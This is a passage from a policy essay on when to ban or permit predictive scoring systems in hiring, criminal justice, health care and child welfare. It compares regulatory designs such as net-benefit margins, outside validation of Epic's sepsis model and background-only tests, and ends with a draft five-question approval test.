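Weak predictions make it harder to justify excluding applicants. When researchers trained two models on separate halves of one Mexican firm's data, the models' rankings of later applicants had a correlation of only about 0.4. If the scores follow bell curves, only about 27% of the applicants in one model's top tenth would also be in the other's, so most of those chosen using one half of the data would have been rejected if the firm had used the other half.

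One answer is a partial lottery, in which the organisation uses the score to exclude clearly unsuitable people, and perhaps to accept a few who stand out, then draws lots among the rest. For decades the Netherlands allotted medical school places through a weighted lottery that gave applicants with better school grades better odds. Creel and Hellman also favour adding randomness, so that the same people do not lose every time. In a 2024 paper, Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson argue that when there isn't enough of a good for everyone with a claim to it, a lottery gives people with weaker claims a chance they would never have under a strict ranking.

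Using a lottery reduces the number of good hires only slightly when the ranking is nearly random. By the Taylor-Russell calculation, a firm that hires the top tenth of applicants using a method with a validity of 0.42 gets 79% good performers. If it drew lots among the top half, it would get 64%. With a validity of 0.19, the figures are 63% and 56%, so the lottery yields 7 fewer good performers per 100 hires, rather than 15 fewer. The firm would also learn how people with middling scores perform, which it can't do if it always rejects them.

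A lottery suits jobs, grants and places on a programme, where somebody has to miss out, but it doesn't suit detention. If a court can't tell which of 100 defendants is dangerous, choosing whom to jail by lottery would be fairer than using a meaningless score, but releasing them all would be better than either.

### Where a ban is best supported

The objections lead to different conclusions depending on whether a decision imposes a burden or offers help. The conclusions also depend on how much better the system predicts than the best simple alternative, which may be what staff do now.

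| | Low skill | High skill |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | A ban is best supported, e.g. detention based on COMPAS | Accuracy is not enough, because desert and privacy may still rule out the use, e.g. the New York bail model |
| Help | Use the simple alternative and spend the money on more places, e.g. Wisconsin's individual scores | Permit the use and check that the help works, e.g. a jobseeker model that clearly beats a one-page checklist |

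Hiring is a mixed case because a job offer is a benefit, but a rejection can be a serious burden if every employer using the same software turns the applicant down. Banning a weak hiring tool would not create more jobs, so the argument for a ban depends on whether its replacement would choose better or spread rejections across more people.

A ban does the least harm when a system predicts poorly and imposes burdens on people. Courts would lose almost no accuracy without COMPAS, because a formula using age and prior convictions predicts nearly as well. Such systems' errors also harm people the state could have left alone. If the simple formula is also too inaccurate to justify jailing anyone, as it probably is for violent crime, banning the software isn't enough. Lawmakers would then have to forbid detention based on any forecast, whether made by a company's model, a points table or a judge.

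## How could a predictability rule be written and tested?

Lawmakers could write a predictability screen in at least six ways. The designs differ in who has to produce the evidence, what it costs and how a poor system could still pass.

| Design | What someone must show | Who and when | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden targets | Nobody can predict the target well enough | Lawmakers, before the ban | Low | Narrow wording, or a list that goes out of date |
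| Minimum accuracy | A result above a fixed mark | Developer, before sale | Low to moderate | The same mark means different things at different base rates |
| Margin over a baseline | A better result than a simple method on the same people | Developer or user, before use | Moderate | The developer picks a weak baseline |
| Proof of benefit | People do better when staff see the score | User, during a trial | High | The trial is too small to detect rare harms |
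| Published error rates | Accuracy figures, good or bad | Developer, at sale | Low | Buyers ignore them |
| Expiring permission | The system still works | User, every few years | Moderate, repeated | The regulator extends the deadline |

A ban on predicting certain outcomes is the easiest rule to enforce, because an inspector needs to know only what a system predicts. But the EU's ban on predicting whether a person will commit a crime covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so systems that also use other evidence can be exempt.

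A trial costs the most, but only a trial can show whether people do better once an organisation uses the system. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until developers had proved them safe and effective in trials. A drug trial can support sales in many countries, but a county's trial of a screening tool mainly shows how the tool works there. The result may also be unclear, as it was in Larimer County.

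With an expiry date, permission to use a system lapses if nobody does the required review. US prisons kept using PATTERN when its yearly reviews fell behind. If permission had lapsed instead, the Bureau of Prisons would have had a strong reason to finish them. The weakness is that a regulator may extend deadlines, as the EU did with diagnostic tests, to avoid switching off many systems at once.

Existing rules for governments mostly require assessments and testing but set no pass mark. Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they use a system. The assessment puts the system on one of four levels, and the higher levels require peer review and a human to make the final decision. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact"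 AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and stop using it if it falls short. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. Neither document sets a minimum accuracy or requires a comparison with a simple baseline, so an agency could probably comply while using a score that predicts no better than age and prior arrests alone.

### Why a margin travels better than an AUC

AUC does not change with the base rate, which makes it look like an ideal pass mark. But the value of a flag does change with the base rate, so one AUC can describe both a useful tool and a useless one. Doctors often use a measure called net benefit, which takes this into account:

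net gain = right flags − w × wrong flags

Here w is the harm of one wrong flag divided by the benefit of one correct flag. The table applies it to the invented tool described earlier, which has an AUC of 0.77.

| Per 10,000 people | Burden, base rate 5% | Burden, base rate 40% | Offer of help, base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 1 | 1/20 |
| Right flags | 350 | 2,800 | 350 |
| Wrong flags | 2,850 | 1,800 | 2,850 |
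| Net gain of the tool | −2,500 | 1,000 | 208 |
| Net gain of flagging nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net gain of flagging everyone | −9,000 | −2,000 | 25 |
| Margin over the better simple policy | −2,500 | 1,000 | 183 |

A rule requiring an AUC of 0.75 would approve all three uses, but one requiring a positive margin would reject the use in the left-hand column. Moving the cut-off for that use would help little, because even the best cut-off gives a net gain of less than 2 per 10,000 people if scores follow bell curves.

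A full test would also compare the tool with a short formula and with the decisions staff make now. If a formula based on two facts had a net gain of 950 in the middle column, the tool's margin would shrink to 50, which could easily be due to chance in a small test. The regulator should therefore choose the baselines and require a margin larger than the likely sampling error.

Somebody also has to choose w, which is a moral judgement. Setting a minimum AUC instead still involves a moral judgement, because it treats a needless detention and a needless phone call as equally bad.

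### What outside tests of a sepsis model found

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In 2021, researchers tested it on University of Michigan patients and found an AUC of 0.63, the figure Narayanan gave the senators. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis in that study, as Liu and colleagues note, although it issued alerts for 18% of all patients.

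One likely reason is that the model counted antibiotic orders as a warning sign. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so some alerts probably gave them no new information. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records.

Three studies tested the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the model's predictions for one group of patients against three official definitions of sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) calculated accuracy both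 per hospital stay and per score.

| Version | Tester | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First | Epic | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | Michigan researchers, 2021 | 0.63 |
| First | Wong and colleagues | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 |
| Second | Dutta and colleagues, by definition of sepsis | 0.85–0.94 |
| Second | Tuttle and colleagues, per hospital stay | 0.86 |
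| Second | Tuttle and colleagues, per score | 0.62 |

The second version is clearly better, and outside tests roughly confirmed Epic's figures for it. But its precision was only 13–26% at a cut-off that caught 60% of cases. The health system with the highest AUC, 0.92, had a precision of 20%. Another system, with an AUC of 0.85, had a precision of 26% because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients.

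The tester's choices also changed the result substantially. Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.94 with one definition of sepsis and 0.85 with another, for the same model and patients. Tuttle and colleagues found about 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted hospital stays, and about 24 when they checked each score against the following eight hours. Their test used the version without local adjustment, so a hospital that had adjusted it might do better. A developer free to choose the definition and the unit of analysis could publish the most favorable figure without misreporting anything.

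Hospitals could run these tests quickly because sepsis develops within hours or days, whereas a prison would need years to check a new tool in the same way. Yet in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version of the product, according to Wong and colleagues. If their permission to use it had expired, they would have had to justify it or replace it.

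### Does the score only restate someone's background?

A model that appears to forecast a person's behavior may be relying mostly on their background. *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?* (Hardt and Kim, 2022) proposes a test for this. The auditor picks background facts that a person could not choose, such as place of birth or parents' education, and measures how well those facts alone predict the outcome. If the full model hardly predicts better, it probably uses little information about the individual beyond their background.

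Hardt and Kim also show how to do this without any outcomes. Under a condition explained below, the following holds:

average of (score − average score in the person's group)² = error of the background forecast − error of the model

Suppose a model predicts which pupils will leave school early in two districts of equal size, where the rates are 30% and 10%. A forecast that gives every pupil their district's rate has an average squared error of 0.15. If the model's scores within each district have a variance of 0.004, its error is 0.146. The auditor can calculate this small improvement from each pupil's score and district, without seeing the model's formula or waiting for anyone to leave school.

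The shortcut works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that among pupils in the same district who score 20%, about 20% leave early. A vendor could cheat by adding random noise, which spreads the scores out without adding information. The shortcut is therefore best used as an early check, and a regulator should compare the scores with real outcomes once those arrive.

Hardt and Kim tried the method on a survey of 28,512 Americans and found that demographic facts predicted who would use a lot of health care almost as well as all the survey data did. For COMPAS, the number of prior convictions seemed to account for all of the score's predictive power. But a conviction is not a background fact in the same sense as a birthplace, and Hardt and Kim accept that the choice of facts is open to debate. The COMPAS result is therefore better read as evidence that the score predicts no better than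 a single fact about the defendant.

A model that fails the background test may still be accurate, as Wisconsin's dropout scores were, but it gives an agency little reason to single out individuals.

### Writing down the question first

None of these tests helps if the system is poorly matched to its purpose. Coston and Kawakami describe three kinds of misalignment. The facts used may have no plausible connection with the outcome, as when software is said to detect criminality from a face. The outcome the system is trained to predict may differ from the concept it is meant to measure. And the people in the training data may differ from the people the system will score.

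They propose a five-part written protocol that an agency completes before it builds or buys a tool. The agency first describes the decision. It then examines whether the tool's target matches the concept it is meant to measure, whether each fact the tool uses has a defensible link to the outcome, and whether the results will hold for other people, places and times. Finally, it weighs validity against other considerations, such as efficiency.

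The most useful prompt is "What would you want to know if you could see the future?" A child-welfare agency might want to know whether a child will be harmed or neglected in the next year. It must then list the outcomes in its records and explain how each differs from what it wants to know. The records show whether each family was the subject of a repeat call, but people report poor families and families of colour more readily at the same level of risk. They show a removal only if the agency investigated.

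Coston and Kawakami prefer open questions to a checklist because yes-or-no boxes encourage staff to assume that the system will go ahead. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) similarly urges US states to decide whether to use AI before discussing how. Coston and Kawakami's protocol is still an outline, and its weakness is that the agency that wants the tool supplies the answers. A rule could require the agency to publish its answers and permit the tool only for the decision they describe. That limit would match the last step of the procedure in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which is to narrow a claim until the evidence supports it.

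### Ways round a rule

The simplest way to avoid a rule is not to report the system. A 2023 California law requires a yearly inventory of the state's high-risk automated decision systems, and in the first one, state agencies reported none. Yet according to Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, and a fraud-detection system had paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020. Around the same time as the inventory, legislative staff estimated that a bill requiring assessments of automated decisions would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year (CalMatters, 2025), which is hard to reconcile with agencies reporting no such systems.

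The next edition, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use. The department surveyed 182 agencies and questioned those that reported something, but each agency still decides whether its system belongs in the inventory, and six agencies withdrew their entries. One untested proposal is to check agencies' declarations against purchasing records and let anyone affected by an undeclared score have the decision made again without that score.

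A developer could also choose an easier target, such as general reoffending instead of violent reoffending. A rule could require the user, not the vendor, to name what the tool is meant to predict, and require the vendor to report accuracy for the most serious outcome the user cites to justify the decision.

Shortening the time horizon can also make a tool look better, although not on every measure. In Wong and colleagues' study, AUCs were higher when the model predicted sepsis within four hours instead of over the whole stay, but precision fell to 2–4%. A developer could therefore pick whichever horizon suits the measure in the rule. The proposed remedy is to tie the horizon to the decision. A bail tool would have to predict outcomes up to the expected trial date, and a tool for hiring permanent staff would have to predict them for at least a year.

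Vendors may also avoid the word "prediction", as Eightfold does with its "degree of match". California's inventory calls COMPAS a "needs assessment" that guides prisoners into rehabilitation programmes, but the same entry says it supports decisions about how closely to supervise people. A rule could cover any score that an organisation uses to rank people or treat them differently, whatever the vendor calls it. If nobody names a target, the regulator would assign one, such as later job performance.

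A general-purpose language model is harder for a rule to cover, because a manager can paste in CVs and ask for the best ten without any vendor declaring that purpose. California State University tried a customised language model for reviewing job applications and then dropped it. The inventory lists that trial as high-risk, so a reporting duty can cover such uses. A screen could put the burden of proof on the employer, who would fix the model version and prompt, score past applicants and compare the scores with the applicants' later job performance. The test should use outcomes from after the model's training data ends, since the model might otherwise recall what happened to an applicant. Changing the model or prompt would require a new test.

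### One draft test, three cases

The following proposal combines several of these designs. A user could act on a score only after answering five questions to a regulator's satisfaction, and the permission would expire after two years.

1. What does the user want to know, what does the system predict instead, and over what time horizon?
2. Has an outsider tested the system on the user's own cases, or very similar ones, from a later period than the training data?
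3. With a value of w set by the regulator, does the system have a larger net gain than flagging nobody, flagging everyone, a formula with at most three facts, and present decisions?
4. Does the score reveal more than the person's background does?
5. If the decision can either help or burden people, has a trial shown a benefit, or will one report before the permission expires?

**Hiring.** An employer wants to score recorded interviews and names supervisors' ratings after one year as the target. As it stands, Eightfold's match score would fail the first question. Suppose an outsider confirms the raw validity of 0.24 that HireVue's staff found. Hiring has a fixed number of places, so the net gain is the number of extra good hires. If the firm takes the top tenth of applicants, about 67 of every 100 hires would get above-average ratings. The figures for interviews, also uncorrected for noisy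 ratings, would be about 60 for unstructured ones and 73 for structured ones. The software would pass at a firm that uses unstructured interviews and fail at one that already runs good structured interviews. The employer would still have to check that the scores differ among applicants with similar backgrounds.

**Reoffending.** A prison service wants to use PATTERN's violent version to decide which men stay in prison longer. The tool fails if w is 1, which is lenient for a decision that takes away months of people's freedom. It flagged about 5,100 men who were later arrested for violence and 10,900 who were not, so flagging nobody has the larger net gain. The tool would beat flagging nobody only if a needless flag counted for less than about half as much as a correct one. Switching to the more precise general version would not help, because it counts minor offences. The same scores might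 pass if staff used them only to offer places on a training course, because w would be much smaller.

**Child welfare.** Allegheny County wants to decide which families to visit. For every 1,000 calls, its tool flags about 240, of which about 115 end in a removal. Suppose the regulator decides that one right flag offsets four needless visits, so w is 1/4. The net gain is then about 84, compared with 13 for visiting every family and 0 for visiting none.

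The county would have more trouble with the other questions. Removal depends partly on its own staff, so it would need a second target that the staff don't control, such as injuries treated in hospital. It already has some evidence on those. It would also have to show that the tool predicts better than a formula based on a few facts, such as the child's age and the number of past calls. Because the tool uses the local poverty rate, an auditor should check how much scores vary among families in the same neighbourhood. The Larimer trial tested a similar tool elsewhere, which is enough to justify a trial in Allegheny but not permanent approval. Under this draft, the county could use the score for two years to choose whom to visit, but not to decide whether to remove a child. It would lose permission if it had not run the missing comparisons and a trial by the end of that period.
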